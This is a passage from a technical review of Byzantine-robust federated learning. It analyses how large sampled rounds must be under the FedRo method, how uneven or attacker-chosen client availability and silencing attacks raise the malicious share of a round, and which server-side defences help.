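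$$P(B \ge \alpha s) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda B}\right]}{e^{\lambda \alpha s}} = \left(\frac{1-\beta+\beta e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda\alpha}}\right)^{s} .$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^\lambda = \frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$. Substituting this value gives

$$P(B \ge \alpha s) \le e^{-s D(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta} .$$

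The same bound holds when the server draws clients without replacement, so it also covers the hypergeometric distribution.

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin flip that lands heads with probability $\alpha$ and one that lands heads with probability $\beta$. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as the coins become easier to tell apart. For $\alpha = 1/2$, each extra participant multiplies the bound by $e^{-D} = 2\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$. This factor is 0.6 when 10% of clients are Byzantine, 0.8 at 20% and 0.98 at 40%, so an extra participant lowers the bound very little when many clients are Byzantine.

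The step from one round to $T$ rounds uses a union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Let $\theta$ be the probability of any exposed round that the operator is willing to accept. It is enough that each round is exposed with probability at most $\theta/T$. Setting $\alpha = f/s$, requiring $e^{-sD} \le \theta/T$ and taking logarithms gives the condition in Lemma 1 of the paper:

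$$s \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(T/\theta)}{D\!\left(\frac{f}{s}, \frac{b}{n}\right)}, \qquad \frac{b}{n} < \frac{f}{s} < \frac12 .$$

If the right-hand side exceeds $n$, the server can draw all $n$ clients, which leaves nothing to chance.

### The smallest safe round

The condition is awkward to use because $s$ appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues get round this by giving $f$ its highest permitted value, just below half of the participants. Lemma 2 shows that a suitable $f$ exists whenever $s$ is at least

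$$s_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\theta)}{D\!\left(\frac12,\frac{b}{n}\right)} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

This is the convergence threshold. The 4 and the 2 compensate for $f/s$ being slightly less than one half. The table gives the convergence threshold for 500 rounds and an accepted risk of 1%, along with the order-optimal threshold, which is larger and matters for accuracy.

| Byzantine share | $D(\frac12,\beta)$ | Convergence threshold $s_{\text{th}}$ | Order-optimal threshold $s_{\text{opt}}$ |
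|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 0.511 | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 0.087 | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 601 | 1,223 |

The number of rounds and the accepted risk affect the convergence threshold much less than the Byzantine share does, because the threshold depends on them only logarithmically. With 20% of clients Byzantine, extending training from 500 rounds to a million raises the threshold only from 57 to 91 clients per round.

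The formula does not depend on the size of the federation. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, a round of 26 is enough whether the server draws from 150 clients or a billion. This makes the result most useful for large federations. In small ones, drawing more than $2b$ participants, which guarantees an honest majority, does nearly as well. That takes 31 participants when 15 of 150 clients are Byzantine, five more than the threshold, but 200,001 when 100,000 of a million are.

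The threshold is also higher than necessary. The hypergeometric distribution shows that, in the federation of 150 clients, 15 participants are enough if 15 clients are Byzantine, and 31 are enough if 30 are. An operator who knows $n$ and $b$ can do this calculation and cut communication by almost half.

Could a much better formula exist? Lemma 3 gives a limit from the other side. For a fixed Byzantine share, a large enough federation and $\theta \le 1/2$, the chance of an exposed round is greater than $\theta$, whatever the value of $f$, if

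$$s \;<\; \frac{\ln\!\left(\frac{T}{3\theta}\right)}{D\!\left(\frac12,\frac{b}{n}\right)+2} - 1 .$$

On this basis, Allouah and colleagues describe their threshold as tight up to a constant factor, but that factor can be very large. For 500 rounds and a 1% risk, the threshold is 57 participants per round when 20% of clients are Byzantine and 601 when 40% are, while Lemma 3 rules out only rounds of three or fewer in both cases. In a very large federation, the sizes actually needed are about 40 and 400, so most of the gap arises because the lower limit is weak. The proof compares the server's draw with independent coin flips, and the error in that comparison can be as large as $(s-1)/(n-1)$. In this example, the proof excludes a round of three only if the federation has more than 100,000 clients.

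Allouah and colleagues also say that any algorithm that samples uniformly will fail to converge with non-negligible probability when rounds have far fewer clients than the threshold. This claim goes further than the lemma, which concerns only the number of Byzantine participants. An algorithm that limits how far a single round can move the model may still converge despite an exposed round.

### How many Byzantine participants to tolerate

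Once the operator has chosen $s$, the best $f$ is the smallest one that meets the condition, because a robust rule becomes less accurate as $f$ rises. This value is easy to find because $D$ increases with $f$ over the permitted range.

For 26 participants, 10% Byzantine clients and 500 rounds, Allouah and colleagues set $f = 11$, although the condition as printed gives 12. A round is exposed only when the number of Byzantine participants, $B$, is greater than $f$, so a bound on the chance of 12 or more is enough to justify $f = 11$.

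The rule must therefore withstand a Byzantine share of 42%, although only 10% of all clients are Byzantine and an average round contains 2.6 of them. The setting is this high partly because it must cover the worst of 500 draws and partly because the bound is loose. In the paper's federation of 150 clients, $f = 11$ leaves a chance of about one in 100,000 that at least one of the 500 rounds is exposed, far below the accepted one in 100. Exact counting would allow $f = 9$.

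This caution raises the lower bound on the robustness constant $\kappa$, and FedRo's lasting error from Byzantine clients is proportional to $\kappa$. The bound is $f/(s-2f)$, which equals 0.125 when every client is present and 10% are Byzantine. With $s=26$ and $f=11$, it is 2.75, or 22 times as high.

### Why returns diminish

Larger rounds lower the error because their Byzantine share varies less, so the operator can set $f/s$ closer to $\beta$. For large rounds the smallest permitted value is roughly

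$$\frac{f}{s} \approx \beta + \sqrt{\frac{2\beta(1-\beta)\ln(T/\theta)}{s}} .$$

The server has to draw four times as many clients to halve the gap between $f/s$ and $\beta$. The next table shows the smallest $f$ that the tail bound permits, again for 500 rounds and a 1% risk, and the resulting lower bound on $\kappa$.

| Participants | $f$, 10% Byzantine | Floor on $\kappa$ | $f$, 20% Byzantine | Floor on $\kappa$ |
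|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11 (42%) | 2.75 | – | – |
| 57 | 18 (32%) | 0.86 | 27 (47%) | 9.0 |
| 186 | 40 (22%) | 0.38 | 64 (34%) | 1.1 |
| 369 | 66 (18%) | 0.28 | 111 (30%) | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 146 (15%) | 0.21 | 260 (26%) | 0.54 |
| All clients | 10% | 0.125 | 20% | 0.33 |

When 20% of clients are Byzantine, raising the number of participants per round from 57 to 186 reduces the floor by a factor of eight. Raising it further to 1,000 only halves the floor, but multiplies communication by more than five.

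Allouah and colleagues express the diminishing returns through the order-optimal threshold. Earlier lower bounds imply that algorithms of this type cannot reduce the lasting error below a constant multiple of $\beta$, even with every client present. Once $f/s$ is itself no more than a constant multiple of $\beta$, a larger round can therefore improve the error only by a constant factor. Lemma 4 guarantees this when $s$ is at least

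$$s_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{ \frac{1}{\left(\frac12-\frac{b}{n}\right)^2},\; \frac{3}{b/n} \right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\theta} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

The first term in the braces ensures that a valid $f$ exists. The second comes from setting $f$ to about twice the expected number of Byzantine participants. When $\beta$ is below 1/8, $D(2\beta,\beta)$ is greater than $\beta/3$, so this choice meets the condition when $s$ is at least $\frac{3}{\beta}\ln\frac{T}{\theta}$.

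The value of $s_{\text{opt}}$ rises as Byzantine clients become rarer, from 369 at 10% to 3,664 at 1%, because the target error is proportional to $\beta$ and is therefore ten times smaller at 1%. If 1% of clients are Byzantine and the operator can accept a larger error, rounds can be far smaller, and ten participants are enough for convergence.

Order-optimality can also hide large differences in $\kappa$. If $\beta$ is at least 1/8, every permitted $f/s$ is below $4\beta$, because $f/s$ must be below one half. A round of 57 is therefore already order-optimal by the standard of Lemma 4 when 20% of clients are Byzantine, and nothing in the proof changes at 186. Yet the floor on $\kappa$ is eight times as high at 57 as at 186. The paper's statement that error is proportional to $f/s$ for rules such as the trimmed mean holds only while $f/s$ is well below one half. A round of about 186 is a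 sensible choice in this example because of the sharp fall in $\kappa$, not because of the lemma.

In a federation of 1,000 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, the server would then sample a little under a fifth of the clients. Allouah and colleagues contrast this with ordinary federated averaging, whose leading error term falls as $1/\sqrt{sT}$, so sampling more clients per round keeps reducing the error. FedRo has a similar term, but it vanishes over a long run, leaving the error due to Byzantine clients.

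### Experiments on two image datasets

To look for a threshold in practice, Allouah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The 150 clients held dissimilar data, and 30 of them were Byzantine. They ran 500 rounds at each sample size $s = 1, 6, 11, \ldots, 56$. Before taking the trimmed mean, the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing from *Fixing by Mixing*, which replaces each update with the average of the $s-f$ updates closest to it. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

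The theoretical threshold for this federation is 57 clients, just above the largest round they tried. A round of that size is sufficient but not necessary, so the threshold doesn't contradict their result. The exact count of 31 for the same federation agrees well with that result. They present the result as confirmation of Lemma 3, but for this federation the lemma rules out only rounds of up to three clients, and it formally applies only to much larger federations.

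In rounds with at most $f$ Byzantine clients, those clients flipped the signs of their updates. In exposed rounds, where there were more than $f$, the experimenters assumed that the Byzantine clients controlled the outcome and set every parameter of the model to zero. A network of this kind cannot recover from that state, because its hidden units all output zero, so the gradients of its weights are also zero and only the output layer's biases can still change. A single exposed round therefore ended the run by design. The experiment tests how often such rounds occur, but not how much damage a real attacker would do in one.

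How often they should have occurred is easy to calculate. The appendix of the paper sets $f$ to half of $s$, rounded down, minus one. (The main text omits the "minus one", which would give an inadmissible value whenever $s$ is even.)

| Participants | $f$ | Chance of an exposed round in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 88% |
| 21 | 9 | 61% |
| 26 | 12 | 6% |
| 31 | 14 | 2% |

These figures explain the failures at 21 and below, but do not easily explain one at 26. The description does not include what happened when the number of Byzantine participants was exactly $f$. If the experimenters reset the model then too, the chance at 26 rises to 31%. Alternatively, the rule itself may have performed badly because the round was small, its updates were dissimilar, and $f$ was so close to half their number.

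Allouah and colleagues also ran experiments that followed their own recommendations, with 15 Byzantine clients out of 150. On FEMNIST, they trained for 500 rounds with 26 participants and $f=11$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they divided the data evenly among the clients and trained for 1,500 rounds with 29 participants and $f=13$. The Byzantine clients used sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, ALIE and mimicry attacks.

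Exposed rounds were practically impossible under these settings. The accuracy curves therefore show how FedRo performs when the rule tolerates 42% or 45% Byzantine clients in a round, but they do not test whether the sampling condition is needed. Two more participants per round in the CIFAR-10 runs would have guaranteed an honest majority every time.

### Assuming that every round is safe

Before FedRo, Data and Diggavi (2021) analysed local steps and client sampling together in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*. Their convergence theorem assumes that Byzantine clients make up at most $1/3 - \varepsilon'$ of the participants in every round, where $\varepsilon'$ is a positive constant. They did not calculate the risk of sampling too many Byzantine clients in a round.

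An earlier version of the work, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), set the limit for the whole federation at $b < s/4$, so that even a round that included every Byzantine client would be safe. Data and Diggavi added in a footnote that such a round was unlikely and that they only needed fewer than a quarter of the selected clients to be Byzantine.

Random sampling reliably keeps Byzantine clients below one third of participants only if each round is large enough. By the tail bound above, staying below that limit in all of 500 rounds with 99% probability takes about 54 participants per round if 10% of clients are Byzantine and about 220 if 20% are. The assumption is therefore reasonable when a server samples thousands of phones per round, but not when it samples 20.

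Data and Diggavi had large rounds in mind, and their theorem needs them for another reason. It has a failure probability of its own, which stems from the random batches on which honest clients compute gradients. Over $R$ rounds, with a Byzantine share $\varepsilon$ among the participants, it is at most

$$R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon'^2(1-\varepsilon)\,s}{16}\right) .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\varepsilon' = 0.1$ and 500 rounds, this bound falls to 1% only with about 21,600 participants. Their aggregation method, a filter that removes outlying updates, is also slow at that scale. According to Allouah and colleagues, its running time grows with the cube of the number of participants when there are more model parameters than participants. FedRo works with any $(s,f,\kappa)$-robust rule, including the trimmed mean, which takes little compute, and can tolerate Byzantine shares up to one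 half.

The older assumption does have one advantage when some clients are available more often than others. Data and Diggavi's theorem still applies in that case, provided the Byzantine share stays low enough, because their analysis lets the server select an arbitrary set of clients, whereas FedRo's calculation depends on a uniform draw.

### What the operator has to know

To use the formulas, an operator needs an upper bound on $b/n$, and the result is sensitive to that bound. For 500 rounds and a 1% risk, the convergence threshold is 7 clients per round if one client in 1,000 is Byzantine and 57 if one in five is. Published estimates of realistic Byzantine shares cover at least that range.

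Underestimating the number of Byzantine clients can leave rounds unprotected. Suppose an operator with 150 clients assumes that 15 are Byzantine and follows the paper in choosing $s=26$ and $f=11$. If 30 are Byzantine, the chance that at least one of 500 rounds is exposed rises from about one in 100,000 to 31%. Overestimating the number increases communication, or reduces accuracy if the operator keeps the round small and raises $f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studies this problem for FedRo.

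Some federations have too few clients available at once to fill a round of the required size. In the earlier example of 25 clients with 5 Byzantine, an honest majority is guaranteed only with at least 11 participants, far more than an average round has. Otsuka and colleagues avoid the need for larger rounds by having the server aggregate stored updates from absent clients along with the new ones, so that Byzantine updates remain a minority.

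FedRo also assumes that every client the server draws will reply. If the server invites 26 phones and only 20 reply, $f=11$ is no longer below half of the participants, and the rule has no guarantee. The server could invite more phones than it needs and skip any round with fewer than $s_{\text{th}}$ replies, though this slows training. This preserves the guarantee only if honest and Byzantine clients are equally likely to reply. When Byzantine clients always reply and honest clients are often offline, the Byzantine share among the replies is higher than $b/n$, and the round size given by the formula is too small.

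## When availability is unequal, correlated or chosen by the attacker

So far, every client has had the same chance of taking part in a round. Suppose instead that each Byzantine client takes part with probability $\pi_B$ and each honest client with probability $\pi_H$. An average round then has $b\pi_B$ Byzantine participants and $(n-b)\pi_H$ honest ones. With $\beta = b/n$ as before, the expected Byzantine share of the participants is

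$$\beta_{\text{active}} = \frac{\beta\,\pi_B}{\beta\,\pi_B + (1-\beta)\,\pi_H} .$$

Maric and Abbas give the same formula. If the two probabilities are equal they cancel, and the share is $\beta$. (Strictly, this is a ratio of two averages and not the average of the ratio, but the difference is small unless rounds are tiny.)

### How a tenth of the clients can fill half of a round

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and always present, while each of the 90 honest clients is present 10% of the time. On average, 9 honest clients take part in a round, and with 9 honest participants the Byzantine share is 10/19, or about 53%. Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in 59% of rounds and make up at least half of the participants in 71%.

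Larger rounds were the remedy when availability was equal, but here they make the problem worse. The Byzantine share of a larger sample tends to be closer to the share among available clients, which is above one half. If the server draws from a very large federation with the same probabilities, at least half of the participants are Byzantine in about 70% of rounds of 50 clients and in more than 95% of rounds of 1,000.

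Byzantine clients have an expected majority when $b\pi_B > (n-b)\pi_H$, which is the same as

$$\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_H} > \frac{1-\beta}{\beta} .$$

Byzantine clients must be more than 99 times as available as honest clients if they make up 1% of all clients, more than 9 times if they make up 10%, and more than 4 times if they make up 20%. If Byzantine clients are always present, the condition becomes $\beta > \pi_H/(1+\pi_H)$. When each client has its own participation probability, the sum of the probabilities over Byzantine clients must exceed the sum over honest ones.

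The table gives the expected share when Byzantine clients are always present.

| Byzantine share of the federation | Honest clients present 50% of the time | 15% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 63% | 71% |

FedRo's formula for round size needs these shares in place of $b/n$. With 10% of clients Byzantine, the threshold for 500 rounds and a 1% risk rises from 26 participants to 50 if honest clients are present half the time and to about 1,090 if they are present 15% of the time, while no number of participants is enough if they are present 10% of the time.

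The first row supports the earlier conclusion about well-protected phone applications. Even if Byzantine clients are always present and honest phones are present only a tenth of the time, Byzantine clients make up 1% of an average round, far too few to form a majority by chance in a round of 50.

### Measured availability

Honest availability of 10% or 15% is within the range reported for deployed systems. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones, which trains only while a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The system served about 10 million daily active devices, of which up to 10,000 took part at the same time. For a mostly American population, the number of participants varied fourfold over 24 hours.

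*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports that between 6% and 10% of the selected phones dropped out during a round, more often by day, when people pick them up. In the appendix's log of about 1.5 million training sessions, the server accepted the results of 75% and rejected those of 22% because they came too late. Another 2% were interrupted.

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes another Google deployment, which trained a model for keyboard suggestions. Rounds finished much faster at night. The model's measured error also rose and fell with the time of day, perhaps partly because different phones take part by day, such as older ones whose batteries need charging before evening.

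Availability can be brief and uneven. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) analysed a week of data from 136,000 mobile users and found that up to 70% of clients were available for less than 10 minutes at a time. Of the 1,000 devices sampled in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026), 213 were available less than 5% of the time and over 60% were available less than half of the time. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected figures from Google, LinkedIn and other sources. Mean availability ranged from 15% to about 50% of clients, with lows of 10% during active hours and peaks of 80% when phones were idle and charging.

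These figures describe ordinary users, so they are evidence only about $\pi_H$. An attacker chooses $\pi_B$ and can, for example, run an emulated phone on a rented server that stays online and reports that it is idle and charging all day.

### Day, night and clusters of exposed rounds

*Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (Rodio, Faticanti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Availability is correlated over time when a phone charges for several hours and is then ineligible for the rest of the day. It is correlated across clients when phones in one time zone charge together, or when solar-powered sensors all lose power at dusk. Satellites show both kinds because orbits determine when a client is in view. Maric and Abbas point out that these times are predictable, which helps a server plan its rounds but also lets an attacker anticipate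 when few clients will be in view.

Correlation in availability over time slows training even if every client is honest. Rodio and colleagues model availability as a Markov chain, in which the next round's set of available clients depends on the current one. Their bound on the training error contains a factor that grows as the chain changes more slowly. For a client that switches between available and unavailable about once every 240 rounds (12 hours, at three minutes a round), this factor is about 170 times as large as for one whose availability is independent from round to round.

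An example shows the effect on exposure. There are 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and every available client takes part. Half of the rounds run by day and half at night. In all three patterns below, each client is available 25% of the time on average. The table gives the chance that at least half of a round's participants are Byzantine.

| Availability | Day | Night | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
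| All clients 25%, day and night | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| All clients 10% by day, 40% at night | 2.8% | about 0 | 1.4% |
| Honest clients 10% by day, 40% at night; Byzantine clients always 25% | 22.6% | about 0 | 11.3% |

In the second pattern, Byzantine clients are exactly as available as honest ones at every hour, but exposure is about 60 times as high as in the first because daytime rounds are small. In the third, Byzantine clients do not follow the daily rhythm, perhaps because they are emulated or in another time zone. Exposure is then about 500 times as high as in the first, with nearly one round in nine exposed. An operator who knew only the average availability of 25% would expect one exposed round in about 4,400.

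Even with the correct average of 11.3%, the formula $1-(1-P)^T$ is misleading. It gives a 91% chance of at least one exposed round in the first 20, but the true chance is practically zero if training starts at nightfall and over 99% if it starts at dawn.

The error is even larger if the same clients stay connected all day. Suppose each half-day has 100 rounds with the same participants throughout. In the third pattern, all 100 daytime rounds are exposed with probability 22.6%, and otherwise none are. The expected number of exposed rounds per day is still 22.6. The formula for independent rounds gives a probability of almost 1 that at least one round in 24 hours is exposed, but about 77% of days have no exposed rounds and the rest have 100 in a row. Attackers can use such a run to push the model repeatedly in one direction, with no honest-majority rounds in between to correct it.

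*Diurnal or Nocturnal?* models the clients available for training as a mixture that shifts gradually between daytime and night-time groups, and reports that this fits practical systems better than blocks that switch abruptly. Exposure would therefore rise and fall over a period of hours.

Drawing a fixed number of clients does not solve the problem, even in a very large federation. In the third pattern, 38% of available clients are Byzantine by day and 14% at night. For 500 rounds and a 1% risk, FedRo's threshold is about 450 participants by day and 35 at night. An operator who used the federation's overall share of 20% would choose 57, which is far too few by day.

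### Choosing when to take part

Byzantine clients can increase their share further by timing their participation. In the day–night example, if they take part in half of the daytime rounds and none at night, each still participates 25% of the time, like the average honest client. But they now make up at least half of the participants in 77% of daytime rounds and 38% of all rounds.

To attack only when honest clients are scarce, attackers have to know roughly when that happens. Local time is a good guide for phones, and orbital data for satellites. Maric and Abbas also mention predicting attendance from earlier rounds and having several Byzantine clients arrive together, but they did not simulate such an attacker. Attackers who stay silent in well-attended rounds avoid sending updates that honest clients would outweigh, and they leave the server with less history from which to detect them.

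Adding fake clients has the same effect as raising $\pi_B$. An attacker whose fake clients are always online needs to match only the number of honest clients online, rather than the number registered. If a million honest phones are each available 10% of the time, 100,000 fake clients match them on average, while making up only 9% of all registered clients.

How often one client can attack depends on the type of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a server sampling a few thousand of several hundred million devices per round will probably never select the same device twice. An attacker with one phone can therefore send very few poisoned updates, but an attacker with many colluding clients can be present continuously and adapt the attack as training proceeds. In a cross-silo federation, even a single member can do this.

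### Harm by silence alone

An attacker can also cause harm by keeping honest clients from replying. *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that does only this, so no client sends a false update. In each round the server draws $s$ clients uniformly at random, and the adversary then silences some of them, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ if clients hold equal amounts of data. The adversary knows all the data and the whole training history, and can choose different clients each round.

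The damage depends on how much clients' gradients differ. If $D$ is the set of silenced clients and $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient, the missing part of the average satisfies

$$\left\| \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in D} g_i \right\|^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \| g_i \|^2 .$$

If nine clients have gradient 0 and the tenth has gradient 10, silencing the tenth changes the average from 1 to 0. The squared change is 1, which equals the inequality's limit for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

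Su and colleagues adapt federated averaging by fixing the weight of each update in advance. When clients have equal amounts of data, the server divides the sum of the updates by the number of clients it invited, not the number that replied, so a round with few replies moves the model less. They measure heterogeneity by two constants, $B \ge 1$ and $G$, such that the clients' average squared gradient norm is at most $B^2\|\nabla F\|^2 + G^2$. If $B = 1$ and all clients have equal weight, $G^2$ is the $\zeta^2$ defined earlier.

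After many rounds, the expected squared gradient norm of the adapted method is at most $8\varepsilon(G^2+\sigma^2)$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than $\varepsilon(G^2+\sigma^2)/8$. The two bounds differ by a constant factor of 64. The server does not need to know $\varepsilon$.

The lower limit comes from comparing a federation where all clients have the same data with one where a fraction $\varepsilon$ have different data and the adversary silences them in every round. The server receives identical updates in both cases, so it can't find the best model for both. The noise term $\sigma^2$ arises because the adversary sees the random batches before choosing whom to silence. It can remove clients whose batches happen to push the model in one direction, so the noise no longer averages out over time. Because the silenced clients can change from round to round, guarantees that assume a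 fixed set of Byzantine clients do not cover this attack, even though silence is a form of Byzantine behaviour.

The upper bound requires $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,B \le 0.1$, so it applies only when at most 1% of the sampled data is silenced. Su and colleagues say that the proof extends to any $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,B$ below 1, with larger constants. Their experiments set $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 0.9, far outside what the stated bound covers.

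In their main image experiment, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ allowed the adversary to silence up to 80% of the participants in each round, but it silenced only about 35% on average. The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, and the adversary silenced only those on a list of 35 valuable clients, chosen from rehearsal runs. An average draw included 3.5 of them. But the adversary silenced the same clients repeatedly, so their data hardly ever reached the model.

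The adapted averaging did better than ordinary federated averaging, and much better than the geometric median and centred clipping. But the comparison with these two robust rules is unfair, because clients took 25 local steps per round under adapted averaging and only one under the robust rules. This difference probably explains some of the robust rules' slower progress.

*Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, 2026) is evidently the journal version of the same study. It has the same four authors and a nearly identical abstract, so it is not independent confirmation. The abstract states that the methods converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. But under the limits in the earlier version, they can converge only up to the lasting error, unless no client is silenced.

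An adversary can silence clients without controlling them. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022) considers radio interference that stops updates from reaching the server, the model from reaching clients, or both. The jammer can attack only a limited number of clients per round on average, and chooses them by how much accuracy falls when each is jammed. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) examines an attacker who drops clients' network traffic. In an image task, such an attacker reduced accuracy by a relative 43% while observing only a third of the participating clients. Poisoned updates from a few compromised clients made the damage worse.

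Silencing honest clients makes poisoning more effective because it lowers $\pi_H$. If availability is otherwise equal, an attacker has to silence a fraction $(1-2\beta)/(1-\beta)$ of the honest participants for Byzantine clients to make up half of the participants in an average round. This fraction is 89% when 10% of clients are Byzantine, 75% at 20% and 33% at 40%. The guarantees of Su and colleagues do not cover silencing combined with poisoning, because they assume that clients send only true updates.

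### Inviting clients at random

Google's server draws its participants at random from the phones that have checked in. A Byzantine client therefore cannot enter every round just by volunteering, and the attacker cannot decide which of its clients the server picks. But the server cannot draw a phone that is switched off, so the Byzantine share among participants is, on average, the share among available clients, $\beta_{\text{active}}$.

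The server could draw clients from a list of all those registered and wait for every one it invites. The invited group would then have a Byzantine share of $\beta$ on average, but the wait would be long. If the server invites 45 honest clients, each present in 10% of rounds independently, the last reply takes an average of about 42 rounds' worth of time to arrive. A Byzantine client could hold up the round forever by never replying.

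A deadline is more practical. If the server waits as long as seven rounds would take, an honest client's chance of replying rises from 10% to 52%, and the expected Byzantine share in the 10% example falls from 53% to 18%. These figures assume that availability is independent over time. If most phones are absent until evening, waiting an extra hour in the morning adds few replies, so the server has to keep waiting into the night.

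Byzantine clients can also gain influence if the server closes a round as soon as enough clients have reported, because they can invent updates without training and reply at once. Bonawitz and colleagues use this rule and invite 130% of the number of phones they need. If 13 of 130 invited clients are Byzantine and reply first, they supply 13 of the 100 accepted updates. Their share can grow by a factor of at most 1.3, and the server could remove the advantage by choosing at random among all replies received by the deadline.

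Google's server also suggests when each phone should reconnect, which is called pace steering. In a small federation, this can bring phones together in fewer, larger rounds. Running rounds only at night would avoid almost all the exposed rounds in the third day–night pattern, but the model would learn little from people whose phones charge by day. Phones follow the suggestions only if they are eligible at the suggested time, and Byzantine clients can ignore them unless the server refuses connections at other times.

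### Limiting how often a client counts

Capping how often clients participate reduces the advantage of those that are always present. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, analyse a rule that makes each client wait at least $R$ rounds before taking part again. They prove that longer waits reduce the bias caused by unequal availability. They study training without Byzantine clients, but the effect on the Byzantine share is easy to estimate.

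If a client sits out $R$ rounds after each participation and is then available with probability $\pi$ per round, it participates once every $R + 1/\pi$ rounds on average. Without this wait, an always-present client participates 10 times as often as one that is present 10% of the time. The ratio falls to $(10+10)/(10+1)$, or about 1.8, with $R = 10$ and to less than 1.2 with $R = 50$. If 10% of clients are Byzantine and always present, while honest clients are present 10% of the time, the expected Byzantine share of participants is 53% without a wait, 17% with $R = 10$ and 12% with $R = 50$.

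The wait also reduces honest participation. In the federation of 100, setting $R = 10$ lowers the average number of honest participants per round from 9 to 4.5. The 10 Byzantine clients can then all participate in the same round, once every eleven rounds, and will usually outnumber the honest clients in that round. A cap corrects the long-run average but does not prevent this coordination.

In federated averaging without Byzantine clients, the server can instead correct for unequal availability through the weights. Rodio and colleagues show that a client's effective influence is proportional to its availability times its weight, so dividing each weight by availability removes the bias in the long run. This would reduce the influence of an always-present attacker, but a Byzantine client that appeared once in 1,000 rounds would receive a very large weight in that round. Their algorithm, CA-Fed,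 may ignore clients whose availability is low and strongly correlated over time. If Byzantine clients are always online, that would remove honest clients and increase the Byzantine share.

Maric and Abbas propose capping the weight of clients whose participation differs markedly from that of typical honest ones, but they did not test this. It would be hard to decide which clients to cap, because some honest phones are available less than 5% of the time and others more than half, and an attacker can choose a rate in between.

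Kardam is an algorithm for asynchronous training, in which the server uses each gradient as it arrives instead of waiting for a round to finish. It caps how many gradients in a row the server accepts from one client, which stops Byzantine clients from crowding out honest ones. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, considers the cap too harsh for asynchronous systems. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), which proposes a competing method, tested Kardam with three Byzantine clients and found that it discarded honest gradients at about the same rate as Byzantine ones. The test measured the cap together with a second filter based on the gradients themselves, so the cap may not be the main cause.

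### Verifying identities

A cap works only if the server recognises returning clients. *Zeno++* (2019) objects that Kardam relies on knowing who sent each gradient, although Byzantine clients could fake their identities. If an attacker can easily create new identities, it can switch to another whenever one reaches the cap.

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so its server does not verify users' identities. Instead, it uses Android's remote attestation to help confirm that a genuine device is running the genuine application. This makes emulated phones harder to use and gives some protection against compromised devices. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop someone from steering the model with many real, unmodified phones. Anonymity also makes a per-phone cap harder to enforce, because the server must link updates from the same phone without identifying its user.

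Identity checks can lower $b$ and prevent the attacker from replacing excluded clients. They do not change $\pi_H$ or help against a genuine hospital whose software is faulty.

### Refusing small rounds

Whatever the pattern of availability, the server can guarantee an honest majority in every round it uses by skipping those with $2b$ or fewer participants. In the federation of 100 with 10 Byzantine clients, it would need at least 21 participants. If the Byzantine clients are always present and honest clients are present 10% of the time, 29% of rounds are large enough.

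But Byzantine clients can exploit this rule by staying away. At least 21 honest clients then have to be present in the same round, which happens in only about one round in 5,600, so training almost stops. The server cannot safely lower the minimum because it does not know whether the missing clients are Byzantine or honest.

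## Why accuracy falls even when honest clients are the majority

A server can make exposed rounds rare by sampling many clients per round or skipping rounds with few participants, but its model will usually still be less accurate than one trained with the plain average on honest clients alone. Robust rules tend to ignore honest clients whose data are unusual, and Byzantine clients can hide small harmful shifts in the noise of honest updates. Intermittent participation makes both problems worse.

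### FedRo's error bound, term by term

Allouah and colleagues put numbers on these losses for FedRo. Let $L$ limit how fast a client's gradient can change as the model moves, and let $\Delta_0$ be the amount by which the starting model's error exceeds the minimum. If no round is exposed, the model $\hat x$ that FedRo picks at random from the run satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla F(\hat x)\right\|^2 \;\le\;& \frac{5\Delta_0}{TK\gamma_c\gamma_s} \\
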